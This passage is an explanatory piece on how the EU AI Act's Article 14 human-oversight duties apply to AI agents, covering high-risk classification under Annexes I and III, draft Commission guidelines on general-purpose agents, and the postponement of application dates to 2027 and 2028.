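Article 14 covers only some agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says agents are not a separate legal category, and the requirements for high-risk systems apply only to agents classified as high-risk. An agent can qualify because it is part of certain regulated products listed in Annex I of the Act, or because its intended use, such as recruitment, appears in Annex III. Software intended only to tidy a desktop would normally be in neither group.

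General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system could count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. An agent that mostly tidies desktops might come under Article 14 if its maker also promoted it for screening job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a lawmaker's warning that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

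The duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Garrigues. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so companies still lacked an agreed standard for human oversight.
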